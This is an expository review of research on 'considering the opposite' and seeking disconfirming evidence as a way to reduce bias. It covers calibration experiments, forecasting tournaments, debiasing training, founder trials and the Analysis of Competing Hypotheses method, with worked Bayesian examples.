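The reviewers in Mahoney's study who liked the results might have found the misprint if they had read as suspiciously as the others did. One way to prompt suspicious reading is to ask readers how they would judge the same study if its results had been the opposite. Considering the opposite means asking oneself this question, or thinking of reasons why one's judgement might be wrong. It requires no new data, but it can only raise doubts that a person can think of unaided.

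### Trying to be fair and imagining the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared this technique with an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible, in two experiments with 150 people. In one, people judged studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Some tried to be unbiased, while others asked themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had produced the opposite result. According to Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, only the second approach reduced bias. In the other experiment, people chose questions to find out about someone's personality, as in Snyder and Swann's studies. Thinking about the opposite personality again corrected their bias more than trying to be fair did.

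Most people probably think they are already being fair, so an instruction to be fair may not suggest anything to do differently. But a strong enough motive can make people judge fairly. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which people judged the evidence without the usual bias when they expected the experimenters to compare their judgements with those of an expert panel, and expected to justify them to other participants.

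Lord and colleagues measured even-handedness, which isn't the same as accuracy. A reader can become even-handed by examining welcome studies more strictly or unwelcome ones less strictly, and only the first would help her find a misprint in a paper she likes. She may also have good reason to trust a surprising result less, as the molecular biologists did, and she would be ignoring that reason if she treated surprising and expected results alike.

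### Listing reasons for and against an answer

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether considering the opposite reduces error. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way and stated how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%. For another ten questions, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer.

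In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote one supporting reason, one contradicting reason, or one of each before stating their confidence. The table compares the answers each group gave with and without listing reasons. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Reasons listed | People | Correct answers | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
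| All, for and against both answers | 68 | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7%* | 0.022 → 0.005* |
| One supporting | 66 | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 55 | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 0.015 → 0.009* |
| One of each | 68 | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 0.012 → 0.006 |

The calibration error is the average squared gap between people's confidence and the share of answers they got right at that level of confidence. When people listed all their reasons, the typical gap shrank from about 15 percentage points (the square root of 0.022) to about 7, and their overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. Writing one contradicting reason reduced the typical gap from about 12 points to 9, but writing one supporting reason made almost no difference. Koriat and colleagues infer that people normally think of supporting reasons without help. Extra effort doesn't seem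 to explain the improvement, because writing a supporting reason took effort too.

Writing a single contradicting reason had only a modest effect. It reduced overconfidence by 2.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and the calibration error by 0.006. Writing one reason of each kind reduced the calibration error by the same amount, though not significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that a contradicting reason works better alone than alongside a supporting one. However, another 44 people who wrote one reason for each answer before choosing between them showed no improvement in calibration. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people wrote both kinds of reason, the contradicting one often just qualified the supporting one.

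Some people also found it hard to argue against their own answers. Koriat and colleagues asked 66 people for contradicting reasons, but 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones, so the table's figures exclude them. The improvement in calibration was still significant when they were included.

Stephen Hoch applied the technique to predictions in 1985 by asking business students who were about to graduate how their job search would go. Their predictions were more accurate if they first thought of reasons why an event might not happen, while thinking of reasons why it might happen made no difference. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports a study in which lawyers stated a goal for one of their cases and how confident they were of achieving it. Asking some of them for reasons why they might fall short, however, didn't improve their calibration. Perhaps the lawyers had already considered those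 reasons, since anticipating the other side's case is part of their work.

### Lower confidence, better calibration and better discrimination

Someone who considers the opposite may become less confident without becoming better calibrated, and she may become better calibrated without getting any better at telling true beliefs from false ones. This last ability is called discrimination. One measure of it is resolution, the average squared difference between the share of claims that are true at each level of confidence and the share that are true overall. If *p* is the share of all claims that are true, the Brier score, for which lower is better, is

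Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + calibration error − resolution

Suppose the woman with ten claims, seven of them true, starts out 90% sure of each. The table shows four ways her confidence might change.

| What she does | Confidence in the 7 true claims | Confidence in the 3 false claims | Average confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts out | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
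| Doubts everything too much | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Doubts everything by the right amount | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Doubts the false claims slightly and grows surer of the rest | 95% | 85% | 92% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Doubts only the false claims | 90% | 23% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Doubting everything equally can improve her calibration, but not her discrimination. In the fourth row, her average confidence rises and her calibration gets much worse, but her discrimination is perfect because she is surer of every true claim than of any false one, so she would know which three claims to check first. In the last row, her average confidence falls by as much as it does in the third, but she lowers her confidence only in the false claims, and her score improves from 0.25 to 0.02.

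In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, listing all their reasons improved participants' Brier score from 0.246 to 0.209. Slightly less than half of this improvement came from better calibration. The rest came from more correct answers and from higher resolution, which rose from 0.009 to 0.018, but neither change was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that listing reasons improved calibration, but weak evidence that it improved resolution.

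The reasons people gave suggest why discrimination might not improve much. People were more confident in the answer they chose when their first reason for it was stronger (a correlation of 0.66). Their confidence was essentially uncorrelated with the strength of their first reason against that answer (−0.02) or of their first reason for the other answer (0). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for contradicting reasons made people less confident in general, but that they still relied on supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of.

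In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein raise the related possibility that the few methods that have reduced overconfidence may have suggested to people how to change their numbers without giving them a better sense of how much they know. If so, considering the opposite could do harm when people are underconfident, as they often are on easy questions. For example, someone who is 80% sure on average and right 90% of the time would become worse calibrated if she lowered her confidence.

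### Whether the alternative has to be the opposite

Many beliefs have more than one alternative. A woman who believes milk upsets her stomach could consider that it doesn't, but she might learn more by considering whether coffee does. Hirt and Markman tested whether considering any plausible alternative, not just the opposite, would also reduce error. They relied on the fact that people who explain how something might happen come to think it more likely.

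In their first study, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, whose answers to a test were equally divided between risky and cautious choices. Students who then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters rated the relationship between risk-taking and success at 10.1 on a 13-point scale, on which 7 meant no relationship. Those who explained why risk-takers might make worse ones rated it at 5.9, and those who explained nothing rated it at 8.2. Students who explained two possibilities gave average ratings between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they explained. Explaining why there might be no relationship therefore offset the other explanation as well as explaining the opposite relationship did.

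In the second study, students predicted a match between two fictional high school football teams. Explaining how one team might win easily made them favour that team, but the effect disappeared if they then explained how the same team might win narrowly. Students who gave both explanations still remembered more of the facts that favoured that team, even though their judgements had become more balanced.

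In the third study, 115 baseball fans estimated in the early summer of 1993 the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their division.

| Victories the fans explained first | Average probability for the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

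The Marlins were in their first season, and hardly anyone thought they could win. Explaining how they might win didn't significantly reduce the fans' confidence in the Expos. The woman might likewise consider only a far-fetched alternative to her theory about milk and wrongly feel that she had tested her theory.

Fans who considered the Cardinals or the Cubs didn't rank those teams any higher than other fans did, but they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, at 2.0 on average, compared with 3.2 among fans who had explained only an Expos victory. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. Thinking of one plausible rival seems to have led the fans to think of others, including the Phillies. Hirt and Markman also cite a 1994 experiment by Derek Koehler, in which people who came up with their own hypotheses before making a prediction considered more alternatives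 and were less overconfident.

In all three studies, the second explanation mostly undid a bias that the first had created. It brought people back to about where they would have been if they had explained nothing, and made them no more accurate than that. Undoing that bias is still useful to someone who has spent a long time explaining her theory to others. But the experiment by Koriat and colleagues is better evidence about everyday overconfidence, because its participants were overconfident before anyone asked them for reasons.

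### When reasons are hard to find

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* that trying to think of as many objections to a belief as possible can strengthen it. They studied hindsight bias, people's tendency to think they could have predicted an outcome they already know. Koriat and colleagues report that earlier researchers had greatly reduced this bias by having people write how they would have explained an event that didn't happen, but that urging people to work harder had made no difference.

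Sanna and colleagues gave 79 students an account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They told most of the students who had won, saying to some that it was the British and to others that it was the Gurkhas. These students then said what probability they would have assigned to that result if they hadn't known it.

| What the students knew and did | Average probability for the stated winner |
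|---|---|
| Didn't know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew who won, listed 2 ways the other side could have won | 54% |
| Knew who won, had to list 10 ways | 68% |

(The students who didn't know who won gave a probability for one side or the other.) Those who had to list ten ways managed about nine on average, which gave them far more reasons to doubt that the result was inevitable. But they found the task difficult, and they seem to have concluded that there weren't many ways the war could have gone differently. Listing two ways didn't backfire, but the fall from 58% to 54% wasn't statistically significant.

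Other experiments have also found this backfire effect. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, hindsight bias increased when people had to list 12 other ways the 2000 US presidential election or a college football game could have gone, unless they blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports that people thought a known outcome more likely when they contracted their brow muscles while considering alternatives, perhaps because this made the task feel harder.

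If the woman would probably have thought of a good objection had she been wrong, failing to find one should make her more confident. But listing ten objections is hard for almost anyone, whether the belief is true or false, so the difficulty has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly affect her confidence.

These experiments measured how people look back on known outcomes, and the effect may differ for beliefs that are still uncertain. People's calibration improved when Koriat and colleagues asked them for every reason they could find, without requiring a set number. Participants listed about three reasons per question on average, counting both sides. It therefore seems safer to ask for the best objection or two than to set a high target.

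### Averaging two estimates from the same person

Considering the opposite can also improve numerical estimates. A number that people see before making an estimate, called an anchor, tends to pull the estimate towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that an anchor influenced experts less if they listed arguments against it. People who give a range also do better if they think about each end separately. In an experiment by Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, people's ranges were better calibrated and centred closer to the truth if they first gave a date they were 90% sure Oscar Wilde was born after, and then a date they were 90% sure he was born before.

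Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed averaging the original estimate with the contrary one. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. Half of the students then assumed that their first estimates were wrong, thought about why, considered whether each was too early or too late, and made a second estimate. The others simply estimated again.

Suppose an event took place in 1800 and a student's first estimate is 1810. If her second estimate is 1780, the average is 1795, which is only five years out, although the estimates themselves are 10 and 20 years out. If her second estimate is 1820, the average is 1815, which is 15 years out and worse than her first estimate. Averaging works best when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, because their errors partly cancel.

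Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the errors of the two estimates, and suppose that *e*₁ is positive because the first estimate is too late. The error of the average is (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2, which is smaller in size than *e*₁ whenever

−3*e*₁ < *e*₂ < *e*₁

In the example, averaging the first estimate with any second estimate between 1770 and 1810 gives a more accurate answer than the first estimate alone. The second estimate can therefore be almost three times as far from the truth as the first and still help, if it errs in the other direction.

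On Herzog and Hertwig's measure, averaging a student's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% for students who considered the opposite, but by only 0.3% for those who just estimated again. Of the 50 students who considered the opposite, averaging made 36 more accurate and 12 less accurate. The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth 13.6% of the time for students who considered the opposite, compared with 7.9% for the other students.

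In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis reanalysed Herzog and Hertwig's data and found no advantage for considering the opposite. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated how much each of a student's 40 answers improved and then taken the median, the middle value. Students who simply estimated again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those who considered the opposite. A repeated answer counts as zero improvement, and zeros near the middle of the list can keep the median from reflecting real gains on other answers.

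Suppose one student's errors on five questions shrink by 20, 12, 0, 0 and −10 years, and another's by 20, 12, 5, −5 and −10 years. Both improve by 4.4 years on average, but the median improvement is 0 years for the first student and 5 for the second. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. It fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 years.

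In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accept that the advantage depends on how one measures accuracy. They argue that people really are reluctant to change their answers, and that a measure of improvement may reasonably reflect this. Both sides agree that averaging two of one's own estimates helps, but the improvement is small. These data don't show that the second estimate has to come from considering the opposite. Herzog and Hertwig cite earlier work by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler showing that waiting longer before making the second estimate also increases the benefit.

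Asking somebody else may reduce error more than questioning one's own estimate. When Herzog and Hertwig averaged each student's first estimate with a randomly chosen student's, their measure of error fell by 7.1%, compared with 4.1% for students who had questioned their own first estimates. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

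## Training studies, forecasting tournaments and field trials

Koriat and Herzog measured the effects of considering the opposite within a single session, while an experimenter was asking people for reasons or second estimates. In ordinary life, people usually have no one to prompt them. To make fewer errors over the years, they would have to learn the habit, keep it up without reminders, and use it on questions unlike the ones they practised on.

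*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports that in early studies, training improved people's reasoning about particular subjects but often didn't help with new problems unless it was extensive, like a statistics course, or people knew they were being tested.

### A game, a video and a business case

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two short courses made for the research agency of the US intelligence services. One is a computer game in which the player searches for a missing neighbour. After each of its three levels, the player hears experts explain confirmation bias and two other biases, sees how biased her decisions were, and practises on new problems. The other is a video that explains the same biases, with examples and advice but no practice or feedback.

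In the game that Sellier and colleagues describe, players learn several ways to test a hypothesis. One lesson uses Wason's four cards to teach people to look for the combination that would break the rule. Another is about a cake that turned out well with honey, margarine and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the player should bake the cake again with sugar and change nothing else. A third tells people who suspect that someone is an extravert to ask questions that would reveal an introvert. The game therefore combines falsification-seeking with controlled comparison, as in the cake lesson.

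Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to the game or the video, and 243 completed the first session. Participants took a test of confirmation bias before the training, another straight afterwards, and a third online eight weeks later, which 196 completed. The effect size is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of individual improvements. Straight after the training, it was 1.09 for the game and 0.38 for the video. Eight weeks later, it was 0.58 for the game and 0.26 for the video. If improvements followed a bell curve, about 72% of players and about 60% of viewers were still doing better at eight weeks than before the training. Players also improved on kinds of problem that the game hadn't covered.

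The people who watched the video became better at recognizing biases and telling them apart than those who played the game, averaging 69 out of 100 to the players' 59, but they reduced their own bias less. Knowing what confirmation bias is doesn't seem to be enough to avoid it. Practice and feedback may explain the game's advantage, but so may its length, since it took about an hour, twice as long as the video.

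There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement could come from having taken a similar test before. The test also counts choosing confirming evidence as bias, but Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests are often the best way to find an error, and Oaksford and Chater defended the cards people usually choose in the Wason selection task. A lower bias score therefore shows that people learned what they were taught, but not that they would be wrong less often.

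Sellier and colleagues used a problem with a right answer. They offered the game to graduate business students at HEC Paris, who each signed up for one session in a 20-day period. In one of their ordinary courses, the students also had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. Nobody told them the case was connected to the game. It is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, with no obvious pattern. Another, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures at which they haven't. A student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold, so the team should withdraw.

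Of the 182 students who had played the game before making their decision, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. The training was associated with 13 fewer wrong decisions per 100 students, a 19% reduction. The paper originally reported this as 29%, but the journal's abstract now gives 19%, which matches the percentages. The trained students had played the game an average of 18 days earlier. Of those who had played it no more than 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played it six or seven weeks earlier. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the group with the longer gap had only 57 students, so the study could easily have missed some fading of the effect.

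The comparison wasn't randomized, because students chose their own sessions. Those who played the game before the case did slightly better on a three-question test of reflective thinking (2.44 against 2.18), and 22 of the untrained students had signed up for a session but never attended. However, the effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for test scores and grades. It was larger among the 94 students who played within three days of the case. In that group, 48% of those who played before the case chose to race, compared with 73% of those who played after it. Students who picked neighbouring days were probably much alike, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

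The students may simply have become more cautious, which is harder to rule out. The study used only one case, in which caution was right. If the game made people warier of every risky plan, they would do better in this case but worse in one where the engine was safe. Trained students were less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues calculated that the lower confidence didn't account for the effect, but only a second case with the opposite answer could show whether the students had become better at telling good risks from bad ones.

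In their written reasons, students who had played the game gave fewer arguments for racing than those who had not (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it (1.23, compared with 1.08). They also made no more use of the temperatures. They therefore don't seem to have searched harder for contrary evidence, but they do seem to have looked for less support for racing. However, they wrote their reasons after deciding, and may have been justifying their choice.

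### Later studies and reviews of training

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues trained 56 experts who had worked on a European country's assessment of national risks, and 116 master's students. Both groups heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and worked through the racing case together. Their confirmation bias scores fell by about as much on questions about floods and terrorism as on general ones. After the training, the experts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions, and the students to more than 45%. This study also had no untrained group, everyone took the second test straight after the training, and the researchers didn't check whether the experts' assessments of real risks became more accurate.

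Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, and 11 of those were about games or videos. In two of them, a training video did not reduce confirmation bias, while playing a game twice reduced it more than playing it once. The racing case was the only test of a realistic decision outside the training. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

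A larger review followed in 2025, covering 54 randomized experiments with almost 11,000 students. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the reviewers' informal account of the work, reports modest effects overall. Games worked better than lectures, and overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. Confirmation bias, however, "proved almost impossible to budge through education". Students could understand it and still look for information that agreed with them. This account is more guarded than the University of Queensland's press release, *Change my mind* (2025), which announced that training can reverse erroneous thinking.

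This is hard to reconcile with the large effects that Morewedge and colleagues reported. The difference may arise partly because they compared people with their own earlier scores, which tends to make training look more effective than a comparison with untrained people does. The reviewers still think education must be able to reduce confirmation bias, but say they are less confident that they know how.

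### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tests accuracy better than the racing case because some events happen and others don't, and the Brier score penalizes needless doubt as well as overconfidence. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence agency that funded the game also ran tournaments in which university teams predicted political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them.

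In an experiment reported in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016), the project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The training took at most an hour. Each year, the volunteers then chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They gave probabilities, which they could change until the answer was known. In the first year, the project gave two kinds of training, one on probability and one on scenarios, which it later merged.

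| Year | Training | People (untrained, trained) | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 152, 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenarios | 152, 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 194, 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | Revised | 116, 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | Revised | 131, 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These scores use Brier's original scale, on which someone who is 70% sure of every yes-or-no answer and right 70% of the time scores 0.42. Someone who is 75% sure and right 75% of the time scores 0.38, and the first year's training improved scores by about that difference. The improvement was statistically significant every year, and the trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each nine-month season. They didn't spend significantly more time on their forecasts than the untrained forecasters did.

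Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that the training improved forecasters' calibration and resolution. The forecasters became better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, so they did not improve only by lowering their confidence. Working in teams also improved both measures.

Chang and colleagues included only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year, so their results would be too favourable to the training if it led weaker forecasters to drop out. Returning volunteers also generally stayed in the same group, so the results from the four years aren't independent.

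Very little of these forecasters' training was about looking for contrary evidence. By the last year, it consisted of ten principles. When trained forecasters explained a forecast, they could tick the principles they had used. The table gives the average score for forecasts where they ticked each principle (lower is better).

| Principle | Forecasts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the event with similar past cases | 580 | 0.17 |
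| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Adjust forecasts when appropriate | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Use mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Review past forecasts | 88 | 1.04 |
| Choose where to spend effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the powerful people and what they want | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Know the norms and rules of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Let other perspectives inform the forecast | 531 | 0.63 |
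| Allow for accidents and surprises | 400 | 0.40 |
| None ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters | 6,622 | 0.49 |

Forecasts were most accurate when forecasters compared the question with similar cases. Chang and colleagues give the example of Iraq before the 2003 invasion, when American analysts thought it highly probable that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Only three of the 18 countries in the Middle East (17%) had such weapons. Starting from that figure gives a forecaster a sensible prior without requiring her to doubt any of her own beliefs.

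Forecasts were worse when people ticked the box for considering other perspectives, the principle closest to seeking falsification. Because people chose which boxes to tick, this doesn't show that considering other views did harm. They may have turned to other views when they were already unsure, just as they usually reviewed past forecasts after getting something wrong. Forecasts with no box ticked also scored better than the average for the rest (0.37 against 0.42, where lower is better).

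The first year's results support the advice more. Scenario training, which taught people to question views, explore and challenge assumptions, and consider several of them, improved scores as much as probability training did. But it also taught people to make their probabilities add up, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases, so falsification-seeking was at most one part of the training. After the first year, the project no longer tested the two kinds of training separately.

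### Open-minded forecasters

Researchers can also use the tournaments to test whether people who already value contrary evidence forecast better. Actively open-minded thinking is a disposition to look for and fairly weigh evidence against one's favoured view. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* lists statements that people rate, such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence". Agreeing that one should disregard evidence against one's established beliefs lowers the score. UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)* describes one such scale as a measure of whether people believe this kind of thinking is good, which someone could sincerely believe while seldom doing it.

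Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, ran three studies in which people estimated or predicted uncertain quantities, with varying control over how much information they collected first. They found that actively open-minded thinking predicted performance, while the other traits they measured, including grit and the enjoyment of thinking, did not. People who scored higher on this trait tended to collect more information, and people who collected more did better. This supports persistence in gathering information more directly than it supports seeking falsification, since the additional information need not contradict what people already believe.

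The tournament results are mixed. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events over two years. Open-mindedness was among the main predictors of accuracy, together with cognitive ability, political knowledge, time spent deliberating and how often people updated their forecasts. But when Chang and colleagues analysed all four years, cognitive ability tests predicted accuracy, while actively open-minded thinking was not a significant predictor. Both analyses cover the first two years, so the difference may come from which forecasters each team included and how it analysed their scores.

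Even a consistent correlation wouldn't show that becoming more open-minded makes a person more accurate. Nobody assigned these forecasters to be open-minded, and the more open-minded ones may also have known more or cared more about being right.

### Founders who test their business ideas

Founding a company is closer to most uses of the advice, because founders test a belief they care about and suffer the consequences of their mistakes. In a trial published in 2020, Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues taught founders in Milan to work like scientists: to set out a theory of the problem they want to solve, derive hypotheses from it, test them rigorously, and use the results to decide whether to continue, change course or give up. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined this trial with three more, in Milan, Turin and London.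 All four trials assigned firms to the training at random.

| Effect of the training on... | First trial (116 founders) | All four trials (759 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning the idea | More likely, but not consistently so | More likely |
| Radical changes of course | More of them | One or two became more likely, and none or more than two less likely |
| Performance | Higher revenue | Higher, with a more precise estimate |

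A radical change of course means changing what the firm offers or which customers it serves. Camuffo and colleagues regard abandoning an idea as a good outcome because it saves founders from spending time and money on a project without potential. They suggest that the training instils "methodic doubt", which raises the standard an idea must meet. But a higher standard will lead founders to give up more good ideas as well as more bad ones.

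Suppose 100 founders each have an idea, and 20 of the ideas are good. Without training, they abandon 40% of the good ideas and 40% of the bad ones. The table compares this with two possible effects of training. In the last column, abandoning a good idea counts as ten times as harmful as persisting with a bad one.

| | Ideas abandoned | Bad ideas continued | Good ideas abandoned | Mistakes | Good ideas among those continued | Cost of mistakes |
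|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40 | 48 | 8 | 56 | 20% | 128 |
| More doubt about every idea | 60 | 32 | 12 | 44 | 20% | 152 |
| Better judgement of ideas | 40 | 42 | 2 | 44 | 30% | 62 |

In this example, founders who doubt all their ideas more make fewer mistakes, but only because most of the ideas are bad. If 80 of the 100 had been good, the same extra doubt would have raised the number of mistakes from 44 to 56. Even when most ideas are bad, extra doubt leaves founders worse off if the good ones are valuable enough. Founders whose judgement improves may also abandon no more ideas than before. Researchers therefore can't tell from the number who stop whether founders err less, and nobody can observe what the abandoned ideas would have earned.

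Revenue and performance are more informative, because if founders had only become more doubtful, the ideas they continued with would be no better on average, as in the second row. Higher performance suggests that they chose better, although the training may also have helped them run their firms.

Camuffo and colleagues tried to check whether the scientific approach was responsible for the results. They scored how scientifically each founder made decisions and used the random assignment to estimate the effect of adopting the approach. The estimate is valid only if the training affected firms in no other way. Here again, it can't separate the effect of seeking falsification from the effects of the rest of the approach. Founders learned to build a theory, state hypotheses and design tests, and they could follow every step using only positive tests.

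Studies have reported different effects of training on how often founders change course. The 2020 trial reported more changes among trained founders, but an earlier version of the larger study, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported fewer. The published version reports that more firms in the trained group changed course once or twice, which Camuffo and colleagues interpret as a more focused search for a good idea. They developed that interpretation to explain the results, so a new trial is needed to test it.

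*The science of navigating business uncertainty*, a summary from SDA Bocconi, the business school where some of the researchers work, emphasizes that the estimates were similar in all the trials. That makes the result less likely to be a fluke of one city. But the larger study comes from Camuffo's own team, and its 759 firms include those in the original 2020 trial. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the larger study as the only replication of that trial, and FORRT has no record yet of anyone repeating the larger study.

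## Tests of procedures used by analysts, investigators and doctors

The founders in Camuffo's trials learned a way of thinking and had to remember to use it. Intelligence agencies, police forces and hospitals can instead require staff to search for contrary evidence, by having them fill in a form or giving someone that role.

Experience alone may not teach people to seek falsification. Rowntree (2012), in *The Role of Experience in the Susceptibility to Confirmation Bias in Pilots*, asked 53 people, 30 of them pilots, to imagine being unsure of their position while flying. They chose which of three landmarks would be most useful for checking it. Most choices were positive tests of the supposed position, and flying experience made no detectable difference. However, two of the three landmarks in each scenario were positive tests, so random choices would have been positive tests two-thirds of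 the time. Also, only 17 of the pilots were experienced.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The best-known procedure of this kind comes from Richards Heuer, an analyst at the CIA. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, complains that most analysts pick the explanation they find most likely, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop if it does, overlooking that most of the same evidence would fit other explanations too. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out his eight-step remedy, usually called ACH.

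The analyst first lists every reasonable hypothesis, with help from colleagues who see things differently. She keeps hypotheses that are unproven but not disproved. For example, she shouldn't rule out deception by an enemy just because she has seen no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs. Second, she lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and anything she would expect to see but hasn't. Third, she draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. She works along each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis. Fourth, she rewords the hypotheses if necessary and deletes items that don't help to tell them apart. Fifth, she works down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely. Sixth, she checks how far her conclusion depends on a few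 items that could be wrong. Seventh, she reports how likely every hypothesis is. Finally, she lists future events that would suggest the situation is developing differently than she expected.

ACH's advice to think of rival hypotheses and look for diagnostic evidence makes sense under Bayes's rule. Its fifth step, which counts the evidence against each hypothesis and largely disregards the evidence for it, is harder to justify.

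Suppose the woman with the upset stomach uses ACH to compare milk, coffee and stress. If stress is to blame, she has an even chance of being ill on any given day, whatever she eats. The table shows how she might mark four items of evidence, with the probability of each item under each hypothesis in brackets. A plus means consistent, a minus inconsistent and a zero neutral. The last row assumes that the three hypotheses were equally likely at the start and that the items are independent.

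| Evidence | Milk | Coffee | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill after a breakfast with milky coffee | + (0.9) | + (0.9) | 0 (0.5) |
| Well after a yoghurt | − (0.6) | + (0.9) | 0 (0.5) |
| Well after a milky pudding | − (0.6) | + (0.9) | 0 (0.5) |
| Ill after a glass of milk | + (0.9) | − (0.2) | 0 (0.5) |
| Number of minuses | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability by Bayes's rule | 58% | 29% | 13% |

The count ranks the hypotheses in exactly the wrong order. Milk's two minuses are weak evidence against it, because a little yoghurt or pudding might well leave her unharmed even if milk is the cause. Each divides the odds of milk against coffee by only 1.5, while the glass of milk multiplies them by 4.5. Stress ranks first because it predicts nothing in particular, so no evidence can contradict it. A method supposedly based on Popper's ideas can therefore favour a hypothesis for lacking the risky predictions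 he admired in theories.

Counting minuses gives the same ranking as Bayes's rule if the hypotheses start out equally likely, the items are independent, each minus reduces a hypothesis's probability by the same factor, and the other marks all have the same effect. Real evidence is seldom so uniform, and Heuer accordingly calls the count a rough ranking, allows a double minus for strong evidence, and tells the analyst that "You, not the matrix, must make the decision". A double minus for the glass of milk would tie milk with coffee, but stress would still rank first. He also suggests that analysts could write a probability in each cell, as in the brackets above. They could then get the Bayesian answer by multiplying down the columns and allowing for the starting probabilities.

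Analysts often use the simpler version. A common software tool gives consistent items a score of zero and adds up only the inconsistent ones. ACH also has no guidance on items that aren't independent, such as the woman staying well after a yoghurt and after a pudding because both contained so little milk. A 2020 experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found that people using ACH tended to count such items separately, even when one perfectly predicted the other.

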